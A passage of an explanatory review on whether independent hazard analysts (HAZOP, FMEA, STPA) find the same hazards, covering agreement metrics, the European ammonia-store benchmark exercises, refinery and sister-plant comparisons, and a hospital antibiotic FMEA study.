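# Do Independent Analysts Find the Same Hazards? Consistency and Reproducibility in Hazard Analysis

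## What hazard analysts produce and how their agreement is measured

Hazard analysis is the structured study of what could go wrong with a system. Analysts list the hazards, which are states or conditions of the system that can lead to harm, then trace their causes and propose mitigations. They usually also rate how severe each hazard is. Engineers in transport, nuclear power and the military have used these methods for decades, and hospitals adopted them later. Designers add brakes and alarms in response to the findings, and a regulator may base its decision to accept or refuse a system partly on them.

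Hazard analysis depends heavily on judgement. Two competent teams that analyse the same design with the same method should produce similar lists of hazards, but the methods do not guarantee it. Researchers have tested this by having several people or teams repeat one analysis. To understand these experiments, readers need to know what the teams write down and how researchers reduce two long lists of sentences to a single number for agreement, which is harder than it looks.

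### From a description to a list of mitigations

The common methods follow much the same steps. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) describes the early ones, in which an organisation assembles an experienced team from several disciplines, gathers documents such as procedure manuals and process maps, and has the team go through the process in order, looking for risks using the method's prompts. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) describes the later engineering work, where analysts estimate how critical each hazard is, search the design for causes, and write safety requirements to reduce the risk.

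Each step builds on the one before, so an early difference affects the later steps. A team that leaves the battery charger out of its description will not list charger fires. When Potts and colleagues compared two methods at a London service for patients on the blood thinner warfarin, they gave both workshops the same diagram of the work so that differences in describing it could not affect the result. Many real analyses start without a shared diagram.

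One example illustrates all the methods. Suppose a company wants to run a knee-high delivery robot on city pavements. A camera feeds a pedestrian detector, a neural network trained on labelled pictures to recognise people. The detector sends the position of each person it finds to a planner, the program that steers, drives and brakes. A remote operator watches several robots at once and can stop any of them.

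In a **HAZOP** (hazard and operability study), the team divides the design into elements, states what each element should do, and applies guide words such as "no", "more" or "late" to that intention to find dangerous deviations. One element of the robot is the stream of pedestrian positions from detector to planner. "No" means the detector never reports a pedestrian. "More" means it reports phantom pedestrians, so the robot halts in the middle of a road crossing. "Late" means a correct position arrives after the robot has moved another half-metre. For each believable deviation, the team records causes, consequences, existing safeguards and any action required. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the international standard for the method, gives guidance on definition, preparation, examination sessions, documentation and follow-up.

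**FMEA**, failure mode and effects analysis, starts from the parts of a machine or the steps of a process. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, list the usual steps: choose a topic, assemble the team, chart the process and list how each step can fail, score the failures, and recommend actions. For the robot, the team would examine the camera, the detector, the planner, the brakes and the radio link. Under "detector" it might write "misses a pedestrian", with the effect "robot strikes pedestrian". The team then scores each failure's severity, probability and detectability, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number (RPN), which is used to rank the failures for attention.

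**STPA**, systems-theoretic process analysis, begins with the losses that the people concerned refuse to accept. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, divide it into four steps. Analysts first name the losses (a pedestrian is hurt) and the hazards that could bring them about (the robot comes too close to a person). Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, the actions they issue and the feedback they receive. Here the operator sits above the planner, the planner sits above the motors and brakes, and the detector's reports flow back up. In the third step the analysts take each control action and look for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. It can do so in four ways:

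- the controller does not give the action when the situation calls for it;
- the controller gives it when it does harm;
- the controller gives it too early, too late or out of order;
- the action stops too soon or goes on too long.

"The planner does not brake while a person is in the robot's path" is therefore an unsafe control action. The last step is to write loss scenarios that explain how this could happen. For example, the detector might mistake a wheelchair user for street furniture, the planner's model of the pavement might show a clear path, and the robot would drive on. No component has failed in that scenario. Leveson developed STPA with such cases in mind because a search for failed components can miss them.

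These methods produce worksheets with different kinds of entries. Leveson and Thomas treat "brake failure" as a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself, and they list confusing the two among the common mistakes. They also advise analysts to keep to about seven to ten system-level hazards and split them into sub-hazards later if that helps. An FMEA of the robot could have more than ten lines for the camera alone. The level of detail also affects agreement. Almost any two teams would both write that the robot must not come too close to a person. They have far more room to differ on the unsafe control actions, because the analyst has to think of a context for each one.

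### Agreement and validity

Inter-analyst agreement is how far different analysts or teams reach the same results when they apply the same method to the same system. Intra-analyst agreement is how far one analyst reaches the same results on a second occasion. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) measured both. It tested methods for explaining past accidents rather than foreseeing future ones, but the same measures apply to hazard analysis. Thirty safety practitioners analysed a fatal collision between an automated Uber vehicle and a pedestrian, then analysed it again four weeks later. The researchers compared each person's two attempts to measure intra-analyst agreement, which would be inflated if participants remembered their first answers; the four-week gap makes that less likely. To measure inter-analyst agreement, they compared the results of ten participants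 with one another.

Validity is how far the results match the real hazards, or an accepted stand-in for them. A stand-in is nearly always necessary, since nobody holds the full list of real hazards for a working system. Shebl and colleagues tried several. They had two hospital teams in one English hospital trust each carry out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, and they then ran four tests:

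- For face validity, a researcher shadowed ward staff and compared what she saw with the teams' maps of the process.
- For content validity, they asked other clinicians whether the teams had left anything out. They approached 56 people and got three replies.
- For criterion validity, they compared the failures on the teams' lists with incidents in the trust's own database.
- For construct validity, they examined whether the arithmetic behind the risk priority number makes sense.

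Potts and colleagues argued that risk analysis is too subjective for any criterion to exist, so they instead tested convergent validity, the degree to which two methods find the same risks. But convergence is still a form of agreement, and the main weakness of agreement as evidence is that methods, like analysts, can agree and all be wrong.

The two FMEA teams in the hospital study agreed on omitted doses only in that both had failed to list them. Shebl and colleagues found 22 usable incidents in three years of reports, and 13 were of a kind the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, in which a patient did not get the drug, and staff reported no other failure as often. The database is also an imperfect yardstick, since it holds only what somebody noticed and reported. The same could easily happen with the robot. Two teams could list the same ten hazards, and so get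 a perfect score on every measure of agreement, while both missed the child lying on the pavement because nobody on either team had asked which postures the training pictures lacked.

When two teams list different hazards, at least one list is incomplete or incorrect. If team A lists 12 hazards, team B lists 10, and 6 are on both lists, there are 16 distinct hazards. Either some of the 16 are not real, or team A has missed at least four real hazards and team B at least six. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* therefore treats reliability as a precondition of validity. Reliability does not establish validity, however, because two teams can produce the same list and both be wrong.

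### When two entries are the same hazard

To count 6 shared hazards, somebody had to read both lists and judge which entries meant the same thing. Suppose one team writes "pedestrian not detected", and another writes three entries: "pedestrian not detected at night", "pedestrian not detected when partly hidden", and "pedestrian not detected in a wheelchair". The overlap depends on whether these three entries count as the same hazard as the first team's entry.

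If a match requires the same content, the two lists do not overlap at all. If each entry may pair with one entry on the other list, the general entry matches one of the three specific ones, so the lists share one of three distinct hazards, or 33%. If a general entry counts as covering every special case, the overlap is complete. Each rule is defensible. The last makes some sense because a missed wheelchair user is a missed pedestrian. But the first team may never have thought about wheelchairs, and the mitigations differ. A lamp helps at night, while the wheelchair case calls for different training pictures. An engineer working only from the general entry might fit only the lamp.

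Entries in real hazard lists often don't match one to one. Potts and colleagues ran workshops using a healthcare version of FMEA and a faster brainstorming method called SWIFT, the structured what-if technique. SWIFT produced "Patient is unaware of invite", while the FMEA workshop had two entries for the same problem, one for an invitation from the hospital and one for an invitation from the community clinic. The researchers counted this as one matched risk in the SWIFT list and two in the FMEA list. Other pairs matched only partly, such as "Unaware of patient transport needs" and a broader entry about patients' special requirements. When two of the researchers first judged the matches independently, their agreement had a kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then added a category for partial matches and reached a consensus through discussion.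 SWIFT had 61 risks and the FMEA 72, and each method found less than half of the other's risks. The gap is large enough that changing a few matches would not close it, but the exact percentage depends a good deal on who did the matching.

Usability researchers also find that different evaluators of the same software report different problems, and they have studied matching in its own right. In 2008 Hornbæk and Frøkjær reported on 50 novice evaluators whose agreement was about 40%. The evaluators matched the problems individually and in teams, and ten independent experts matched them too. All of these matchings showed roughly the same level of disagreement between evaluators, but the matchers fundamentally disagreed about which problems were the same. Similar percentages can therefore come from quite different pairs. Hornbæk and Frøkjær concluded that matching is a key determinant of measured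 agreement, and proposed that researchers stop assuming a correct matching exists. In *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions* (2008), they gave 52 novices one set of problem descriptions and four matching techniques, one of which grouped problems by the similarity of their solutions. The techniques produced different groupings and different numbers of unique problems.

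Software can make the matching repeatable, but it can't determine which matching rule is right. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which several language models carry out an STPA and a program compares their results. The original version compared identifiers, and it reported 100% disagreement whenever two models gave the same controller synonymous names. The replacement removes common words and pairs entries that share enough of the remaining words. Such a rule would pair "pedestrian not detected" with "pedestrian not detected at night", but not with "wheelchair user unseen by camera". As a check, Tetteh and colleagues ran a third matcher on the same outputs, which converts each sentence into a vector representing its meaning and compares the vectors. For losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints, word overlap gave agreement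 figures 43 to 61 percentage points lower than the meaning-based matcher did. They regard the meaning-based figure as an upper bound, which seems right because such a matcher may well pair "brakes too early" with "brakes too late", and an engineer would not.

### The formulas

Once a matching rule has settled which hazards are shared, the arithmetic needs four counts.

| | B lists it | B does not list it |
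|---|---|---|
| **A lists it** | a = 6 | b = 6 |
| **A does not list it** | c = 4 | d = ? |

The unknown count d stands for the hazards that neither team listed. Several measures do without it.

| Measure | Formula | Value for these lists |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage overlap, share of A's list | a / (a + b) | 6/12 = 50% |
| Percentage overlap, share of B's list | a / (a + c) | 6/10 = 60% |
| Jaccard index | a / (a + b + c) | 6/16 = 0.375 |
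| F-measure | 2a / (2a + b + c) | 12/22 = 0.545 |

"Percentage overlap" has no fixed definition, and authors differ over what to divide by. Tetteh and colleagues divide the number of shared hazards by the length of the longer list, which here gives 50%. The F-measure divides it by the average length of the two lists. The Jaccard index divides it by the number of hazards on either list, which makes it the strictest of these measures. Unequal lengths also limit the Jaccard score. Under one-to-one matching, lists of 61 and 72 entries can score at most 61/72, or 0.85, even if every entry on the shorter list has a match.

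Other measures come from signal detection, where an observer answers "yes" or "no" and each answer is checked against a reference. If we treat analyst A as the observer and analyst B as the reference, then a is the number of hits, b the number of false alarms, c the number of misses and d the number of correct rejections.

- Hit rate = hits / (hits + misses) = a / (a + c)
- False alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections) = b / (b + d)

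The hit rate is 0.60, and it falls to 0.50 if B's list is used to predict A's. "False alarm" is an unfortunate name here because B's list is not the truth, and a hazard that only A found may be the most important one in the study.

Cohen's kappa takes both kinds of agreement, shared entries and shared omissions, and corrects for what chance would produce:

- kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

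Calculating kappa requires d, the number of candidate hazards that neither team lists. Suppose there are 40 candidates, so that d is 24. The teams agree on 6 + 24 = 30 of the 40, an observed agreement of 0.75. Team A lists 30% of the candidates and team B lists 25%. If they chose at random, both would list a given candidate with probability 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075, and both would omit it with probability 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525. Chance agreement is therefore 0.60, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375, which equals the Jaccard index only by coincidence.

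The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) also uses all four counts. It runs from −1 to +1 and measures how well one analyst's yes/no judgements predict another's:

- MCC = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)]

With 40 candidates, the MCC is (144 − 24) / √(12 × 10 × 28 × 30) = 120/317, or about 0.38. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* classes an MCC of 0.2 as weak, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as strong, so the agreement between teams A and B is between weak and moderate.

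Severity scores and other numbers need a different measure, usually the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the hazards rather than from differences between the people who scored them. Its stricter form, which measures absolute agreement, also falls when one team scores consistently higher than the other. If one team scores three hazards 3, 5 and 8 and another scores them 5, 7 and 10, an ordinary correlation is 1, while the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement is 0.76. When teams draw up their own lists, only hazards that both teams listed have two scores to compare. For teams A and B that means 6 hazards out of 16, and those may well be the obvious ones on which people find it easiest to agree.

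### One pair of lists, many scores

The figure of 40 candidates came from nowhere in particular. Here is what happens to the same two lists when somebody picks another number.

| Candidate hazards | Neither team lists (d) | Jaccard | Raw agreement | False alarm rate (A predicts B) | Kappa | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0.375 | 38% | 1.00 | −0.43 | −0.45 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.375 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
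| 40 | 24 | 0.375 | 75% | 0.20 | 0.375 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 84 | 0.375 | 90% | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 984 | 0.375 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Neither team has altered a word. With 20 candidates they agree no better than chance, and with 100 they are close to "moderate".

Kappa suits data in which the items that neither rater marked can be counted. *Sleep spindle alterations in patients with Parkinson's disease*, for instance, gives the formula for pairs of experts who mark short bursts of brain activity on a sleep recording. The recording contains a definite number of samples, so the number that neither expert marked is known. A delivery robot has no definite number of possible hazards, so the hazards that both teams left out can't be counted. *F-measure* (2025), a statistics tutorial, covers material that raters divide up differently and whose true number of parts is unknown. It shows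 that kappa approaches the F-measure as the number of items that neither rater marked grows very large. In the last row of the table, kappa is 0.54 and the F-measure is 0.545. The two converge because teams picking at random from a very large set of possible hazards would almost never pick the same one, which leaves almost no chance agreement among the listed hazards to correct for.

A researcher who wants to use kappa or MCC must construct the missing count of hazards that neither team listed. One way is to pool every hazard that anyone in the study listed. The score for teams A and B then depends on how many other teams took part, and tends to rise as more teams add hazards of their own. Another way is to count the slots that the method creates. An STPA with ten control actions and four ways for each to be unsafe has 40 slots. A more detailed control structure with 25 control actions has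 100. If the teams fill and share as many slots as before, the more detailed diagram alone raises kappa from 0.375 to 0.49.

Researchers can also give every analyst the same list of contributory factors to classify, as in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*. This removes most of the matching problem, along with the work of finding the factors. For one method, AcciMap, participants assigned each of 37 factors to one of eight levels of the road system, from equipment up to government. An analyst who put a factor on the same level both times scored one hit and seven correct rejections. If an analyst put every factor on a different level the second time, each factor would yield one miss, one false alarm and six correct rejections. The hit rate would be zero, but the false alarm rate would be only 1/7, or 14%, which is within the 20% that the study treats as acceptable. The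 paper attributes its low false alarm rates to the large number of correct rejections and calls this an artefact of the design, so its hit rates and MCC values deserve more weight.

Another problem with the missing count, whatever value is chosen for it, is that it combines candidates that both teams considered and rightly dismissed with real hazards that both teams overlooked, whose number can at best be estimated. Kappa and MCC count both as agreement. If omitted doses had been on a list of candidates in the hospital study, the teams' agreement score would have been higher because neither team thought of them.

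Published figures are therefore hard to compare. Teams A and B alone produce an overlap of 60%, a Jaccard index of 0.375, a kappa of 0.49 and a raw agreement of 90%. Studies also differ in whether they compare individuals or teams, and in whether the entries are broad hazards or narrow causes. Ten analysts make 45 pairs, but a study that counts each pair in both directions reports 90 comparisons, which can be misleading because the second 45 repeat the first for a symmetrical measure such as MCC. The most useful data a study can report are the length of each list, the number of shared entries and the rule used to decide which entries were shared. Readers can then calculate the Jaccard index and the F-measure without guessing how many hazards nobody listed.

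## HAZOP and chemical plants: what happened when several teams studied the same site

Chemical engineers developed HAZOP. Some of the largest experiments in repeated risk analysis also took place at chemical sites, partly because the European Union's Seveso directives require companies that hold large amounts of dangerous substances to give the authorities a risk analysis. Planners use these analyses to decide, for example, how close to a plant people may live. If the results depend on who did the analysis, two towns next to similar plants can end up with very different safety zones.

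### Two European exercises on ammonia

Between 1988 and 1990, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) had 11 teams from several countries each carry out a risk analysis of the same site, identified in CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, as an ammonia store. One Belgian team combined the chemical company Solvay with nuclear safety specialists, who planned to use methods from their own industry. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) recall in *ASSURANCE* that the 11 teams' results differed very widely and that the organisers could not trace the sources of the differences in enough detail. A final risk figure depends on a long series of choices, so comparing two figures doesn't show which choices differed.

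The JRC and Denmark's Risø National Laboratory therefore organised a second exercise, the ASSURANCE project, which ran from May 1998 to April 2001. It broke the work into stages and compared the results after each one. Seven teams took part, from a consultancy, a university, a national regulator and several research institutes. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) gives the full account.

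The teams analysed a working ammonia store that supplied a fertiliser factory. Ammonia is a toxic gas that can be stored as a liquid by chilling it or keeping it under pressure. The site had one tank holding 15,000 tonnes at −33 °C and ten pressurised tanks holding up to 100 tonnes each. Ships, trucks and a pipeline brought the ammonia in.

All seven teams received the same documents and went on the same two-day visit. The organisers circulated the answers to the teams' questions, and the teams agreed on common assumptions for anything the answers didn't cover. To hide the plant's identity, the organisers invented its surroundings and weather and put more people near the fence than live there. They left out detailed study of management and human factors. Teams working separately would have none of this help, so ordinary practice probably produces less agreement than ASSURANCE did.

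### Looking for hazards

Each team chose its own way of finding hazards. Lauridsen and colleagues sort the methods into three families:

- Top-down methods begin with a major release and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The main example was the Master Logic Diagram, which looks like an upside-down tree.
- Bottom-up methods begin with a deviation or a failed device and ask whether it could lead to a major accident. HAZOP belongs here, along with the what-if technique SWIFT and several others.
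- Checklist methods divide the plant into areas and go through the known kinds of release in each, drawing on past accidents or national standards.

The teams combined complementary methods, which makes it impossible to attribute any particular result to HAZOP. The methods also differed between teams, so if a team using HAZOP missed something that a team using a checklist found, the design can't show whether the method or the people caused the difference.

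The teams' scenarios differed substantially in detail, but every team identified the most important hazardous events, meaning those likely to cause damage beyond the site boundary. This is the project's most encouraging result, but its strength is hard to judge. Lauridsen and colleagues give no list lengths or counts of matches, and the consortium kept the teams' own reports confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate a Jaccard index. Only a limited number of events at an ammonia store could cause damage beyond the site, and any competent team would list the bursting of a 15,000-tonne tank.

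Even when teams listed the same accident, they did not always mean the same thing by it. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the chilled tank to mean that the whole contents escape into the air at once. Others assumed the inner steel tank breaks but the outer concrete wall holds the liquid, so that only vapour gets out through the damaged roof. One team assumed that 40% of the roof gives way. A comparison of lists would count all of these as a match. The teams' estimates of how far a deadly cloud would spread ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres, which Lauridsen and colleagues attribute mainly to the differing definitions.

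### The same accident, thousands of times more likely

For the numerical stage, the organisers picked 11 accidents from one team's list and asked every team to assess them. Six teams estimated how many times a year each accident would happen. Their first estimates for a break in a 10-inch pipe differed by a factor of 20,000, mostly because they had made different assumptions about the pipe's length and use. One team had assumed 10 metres of pipe and two had assumed 900. Some had assumed the pipe was in use all year round, and one had assumed 20 hours. The organisers then gave all the teams the same pipe length, hours of use and number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated.

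The table shows the highest estimate divided by the lowest, before and after this correction. The last column gives the same ratio for the distance at which the gas cloud would still kill about 1% of people exposed for half an hour.

| Accident | Frequency, first round | Frequency, common inputs | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in 10-inch pipe (chilled ammonia) | 20,000 | 6 | 43 |
| Break in 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 | 3 |
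| Break in 8-inch feed pipeline | 42 | 26 | 9 |
| Burst pressurised tank | 26 | 33 | 7 |
| Ruptured tank on a ship | 248 | 248 | 154 |
| Broken or disconnected ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 615 | 19 |
| Burst tank on a truck | 150 | 3,133 | 7 |
| Broken or disconnected truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 | 3 |

When the teams recalculated with common inputs, their estimates for most of the pipes moved much closer together. Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the range shrank to one or two orders of magnitude everywhere except for the truck unloading arm, but in their own figures the spread for the truck's tank grew about twentyfold, because one team raised its estimate by a factor of more than 600.

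The truck unloading arm is the jointed pipe that connects a truck to the plant. Estimates of how often it fails ranged from about once in seven million years to about once in 480 years, a factor of 14,000. The team with the highest estimate had split the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves off while still connected, a flange (the joint between two pipes) is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. Published failure data existed only for the arm breaking, so the team used its judgement for the other three causes, which made up most of its total. Without that team, the estimates differ by a factor of 40.

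Lauridsen and colleagues call the high estimate exceptionally pessimistic, and perhaps it was. But trucks do drive off with hoses attached, and a team that leaves this out because no database covers it has in effect set its probability to zero. Some of the difference in estimated frequency therefore comes from differences in which hazards the teams identified.

### Agreement on order

Lauridsen and colleagues found good consensus on ranking among the six teams that used probabilities, despite the spread in their estimates. In the recalculated figures, all six teams rank the ship unloading arm as the most likely source of an accident, though their estimates for it differ by a factor of 615. Four teams rank the truck's tank last, and two rank the chilled tank last. The teams agree less on the rest of the list. Two rank the truck unloading arm second, and another ranks it third from last.

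Teams can rank risks in much the same order even when their estimates differ, because a cautious team tends to be cautious throughout. If it takes all its failure rates from a database with high values, all its estimates rise and the ranking changes little.

The seventh team used a deterministic method. It put each accident in one of four likelihood classes by counting how many independent failures the accident required. Accidents in the most likely class required only one failure, and those in the least likely class required more than three. The team put the ship unloading arm accident in the least likely class, although four of the other six teams had ranked it most likely in the first round. The truck tank accident, which the other teams generally considered least likely, ranked near the top.

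Lauridsen and colleagues attribute the reversal to this team counting barriers without considering how reliable they were. Three independent barriers that each fail one time in ten will together let an accident through once in 1,000 attempts. A single barrier that fails once in 10,000 attempts is ten times more reliable, but scores worse on a simple count. An operator who tackled the most likely accidents first would start at the truck station based on the deterministic analysis, but at the ship terminal based on most of the others.

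### "Operational" uncertainty

Risk analysts usually recognise two kinds of uncertainty: aleatory, which comes from chance, such as the wind direction on the day of a leak, and epistemic, which comes from missing knowledge. Lauridsen and colleagues found that these did not cover what they had seen, and used the term "operational" uncertainty for the spread in results that comes from analysts' choices. Analysts choose which database to use, which number to take from it, where to draw the study's boundary and which model to run, and the national regulator's expectations also affect the results. Even analysts who use the same computer program can get significantly different results.

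Two of the ammonia accidents show the difference between epistemic and operational uncertainty. When chilled ammonia spills from a ship onto water, some dissolves and some evaporates. The teams' estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8% to 60%, and their estimates of how far the deadly cloud would reach ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. Much of that uncertainty is epistemic, and better experiments would reduce it. The disagreement over the chilled tank is operational, because the teams took "catastrophic rupture" to mean different accidents, which experiments cannot resolve.

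A later exercise on a made-up hydrogen filling station had the same problem. In *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods* (Ham, Marangon and colleagues, 2011), nine partners first analysed the station in their own ways. Of two groups that sorted scenarios on a colour-coded risk matrix, one placed more than 20 in the red zone and the other placed everything in green, partly because their scales differed. The results were so hard to compare that the organisers added a second stage with four exactly specified leaks. Estimates of the explosion pressure from one leak inside the compressor building still ranged from 0.2 to 12 bar, probably because some analysts assumed the walls would give way early and others assumed they would hold.

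Operational uncertainty is also hard to detect from a single analysis. Lauridsen and colleagues recall an earlier exercise on system reliability in which each team gave an error range for its estimate. These ranges were significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. An authority that receives only one report, even one with error ranges, therefore can't tell from it what another competent team would have concluded.

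Modellers of gas clouds can check their results against measurements, but a HAZOP team has nothing comparable to check its list of hazards against. *Pressure-Liquefied Ammonia Jet Dispersion* describes an exercise that ran from 2021 to 2024, in which 21 teams simulated releases of pressurised ammonia and compared their results with field trials from the 1980s and 1990s.

### What the spread does to a town plan

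ASSURANCE also examined how the disagreement affected decisions about land use. European countries use two main approaches to these decisions. A consequence-based approach, as in France, estimates how far the harm from a set of serious accidents would reach. A risk-based approach, as in the Netherlands, also accounts for how likely each accident is.

Using the consequence-based approach, one team calculated that the lethal zone around a burst pressurised tank would extend 570 metres, while another calculated 3,800 metres. In the risk-based approach, planners draw a line around the area where a person who stayed there all year would face more than a given chance of being killed. Five teams produced results that could be compared. For a chance of one in a million per year, the Dutch limit for new plants, the average radius of this area ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres. For one in 100,000, the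 limit for existing plants, it ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres, so the largest zone had about 110 times the area of the smallest.

The Dutch system adds a test for accidents that kill many people at once. The yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people should stay below 10⁻³/N². At a frequency of one in 100,000 per year, the limit is 10 deaths, and the teams' estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000. Every team found that the plant failed the test, but the organisers had deliberately crowded the invented neighbourhood, which made a clear failure likely. In a real town with fewer people nearby, some of these teams might have passed the plant and others failed it. Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the difference between teams can be greater than that between the national approaches.

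### Why agreement on big accidents doesn't carry over to prevention

Lauridsen and colleagues rated how much each factor contributed to uncertainty in the calculated risk, giving the definition of the scenario five stars and differences in hazard identification only two. They explain in a footnote that hazard identification rated low because every team found the scenarios that mattered for the risk calculation. Applying the rating to accident prevention would be misleading, because the methods differ greatly in their ability to identify hazards and the corresponding preventive measures.

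A planner drawing a safety zone needs to know that the truck unloading arm can come off and how much ammonia would escape, while an engineer trying to keep the arm attached needs to know the causes. An interlock that keeps the brakes on while the arm is connected stops the truck from moving too soon, but it does nothing about a badly made joint. Two teams could therefore agree entirely on the accident and still fit different safeguards. Most HAZOPs are done to identify such safeguards, and ASSURANCE offers little evidence that teams agree on them.

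A third JRC exercise addressed this problem more directly by having people review an existing analysis. Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini (2007), in *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment*, gave ten officials and risk experts from central and eastern Europe and Cyprus a simplified HAZOP of a Hungarian food plant. In its worst accident, a rail wagon ruptured and released 54 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, and the only cause listed was a collision with another wagon. Six of the ten reviewers thought other causes were missing and suggested corrosion, overheating, design errors and a nearby fire. Yet all ten said the authorities in their countries would accept the analysis.

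The reviewers were given a finished analysis, yet their opinions varied at least as much as the results of earlier exercises in which teams had started from scratch. The reviewers also pointed out that when an analysis doesn't mention the hazards it has screened out, an inspector often has to do a new hazard identification to check that the list is complete.

### The same unit, analysed twice

In *Results Matter*, MacGregor describes two analyses of a refinery's coking unit, which heats heavy oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. One team did a HAZOP. Another team later used Process Flow Failure Modes (PFFM), in which analysts follow the flow through the plant and ask what happens as each component fails. The two teams had one member in common, an operator. For the same equipment, the HAZOP team listed 688 causes and the PFFM team listed 1,470.

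MacGregor then removed every cause that was essentially the same in both sets of worksheets, which left 95 found only by the HAZOP and 1,024 found only by the PFFM review. Thus 86% of the HAZOP's causes had a counterpart in the other review, but only 30% of the PFFM causes did. The Jaccard index is between 0.28 and 0.35, depending on which team's count of the shared causes is used. The two counts differ because HAZOP worksheets often repeat a cause under several deviations.

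MacGregor concludes that PFFM is the better method, and some of the HAZOP's omissions look serious. In the part of the unit that MacGregor examined closely, for example, the HAZOP did not consider fires from burning pools or jets of fuel. But MacGregor promotes PFFM, and the team changed along with the method. The PFFM review also started from a list of causes filled in before the meeting. Longer lists are not always better, either. The PFFM review listed more than twice as many causes as the HAZOP but made only about a third more recommendations.

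In MacGregor's comparison at a simpler heavy-oil facility, PFFM yielded 93 causes from the drawings alone, compared with 58 from the HAZOP. The longer PFFM list still omitted five causes that the HAZOP team found. Identifying these required knowing where equipment stood and how staff maintained it, which the drawings could not show.

### "Identical" plants

Many companies run the same process at several sites, and each site carries out its own HAZOP. Researchers can therefore compare repeat analyses without commissioning new ones. *PHAs at Identical Plants* (Schmidt and Herbig, 2019) compared the HAZOPs for two processes, each of which ran at several sites. It found that a hazard was as likely to appear in only one site's HAZOP as in all of them.

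A simple model gives a rough detection rate from this. Assume that each of n sites finds any given hazard with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that exactly one site finds it is n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and the chance that all of them do is pⁿ. The two are equal when p is 0.67 for two sites, 0.63 for three and 0.60 for five. On this model, each site would find about 60% to 67% of the hazards, and the Jaccard index for any two sites would be between 0.43 and 0.50. Real hazards are not equally easy to find, so there are probably some that nearly every site lists and others that most sites miss.

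Some of the disagreement may also reflect real differences between sites. Schmidt and Herbig acknowledge that facilities are rarely identical, and a hazard that only one site listed may exist only there. A delivery robot in a city with tram tracks faces a danger that the same model in a city without them does not. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, surveyed ten oil and gas operators in the early 1990s and found that they tended to treat a HAZOP of one installation as sufficient for a set of similar ones. The researchers objected that even small differences between installations can be significant. A hazard found at one site is still worth checking for at the others. Downes reports in *The Benefits of Comparing Similar Hazards across 'Sister' Plants* that the chemical company FMC compared hazards across its hydrogen peroxide plants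 around the world and found substantial benefits.

Schmidt and Herbig reject the common belief that HAZOPs are objective, meaning that different teams studying the same process will get the same results. They see the value of a HAZOP in the discipline it imposes on a team and in its record of the team's subjective judgements. This seems to fit the chemical industry's experience. The guide words make a team consider "no flow" and "more pressure" at every point in the design, but the team must already know enough to think of a hazard such as the truck driving off.

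The offshore survey found that the quality of the records varied, which matters if documentation is half of a HAZOP's value. Some companies made an entry for every guide word, even when the team found no hazard. Others recorded all hazards, including those the design already protected against. A few recorded only the points that called for action. Under that last policy, a hazard that the team discussed and judged to be under control does not appear in the worksheet, and anyone who later compares that worksheet with another team's will count the hazard as missed.

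## FMEA: separate teams, different failures, different priorities

In the refinery comparison, both the team and the method differed, so either could explain the longer list. Shebl and colleagues kept the method the same. In 2009, two teams, each at a different large teaching hospital, carried out an FMEA of antibiotic use. Of the 70 doctors, nurses, pharmacists, laboratory staff and managers invited, 14 took part.

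### The antibiotic study, step by step

The teams largely agreed about what happens on the wards. Both described five major steps: starting the antibiotic, prescribing it, administering it, monitoring it, and stopping or continuing the treatment. The researcher who shadowed ward staff recorded the same main steps. The teams' maps differed in detail, however. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, a review for medical laboratories, counts 23 sub-processes on the first team's map and 29 on the second's. The teams used these sub-processes to look for failures, so their analyses may have begun to diverge when they drew the maps.

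Each team then listed 50 failures, and 17 of them were on both lists. This one result can yield three percentages:

- 34%, the share of either team's list that the other team also had (17 of 50);
- 20%, the Jaccard index (17 of the 83 distinct failures);
- 17%, the figure that Shebl and colleagues published (17 of the 100 entries on the two lists).

The published figure divides the number of shared failures by the combined length of the two lists, which counts each shared failure twice, so two identical lists would score only 50%. Anyone who reads it as the share of one team's failures that the other team found will underestimate the agreement by half. The Jaccard index of 20% is comparable with the HAZOP figures, and it is lower than both the 28% to 35% at the refinery and the rough estimate of 43% to 50% for "identical" plants. The index also depends on the rule for matching failures, but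 the rule would have to be very wrong to change the finding of low agreement. If twice as many failures really matched, the index would still be only 34 of 66, or 52%.

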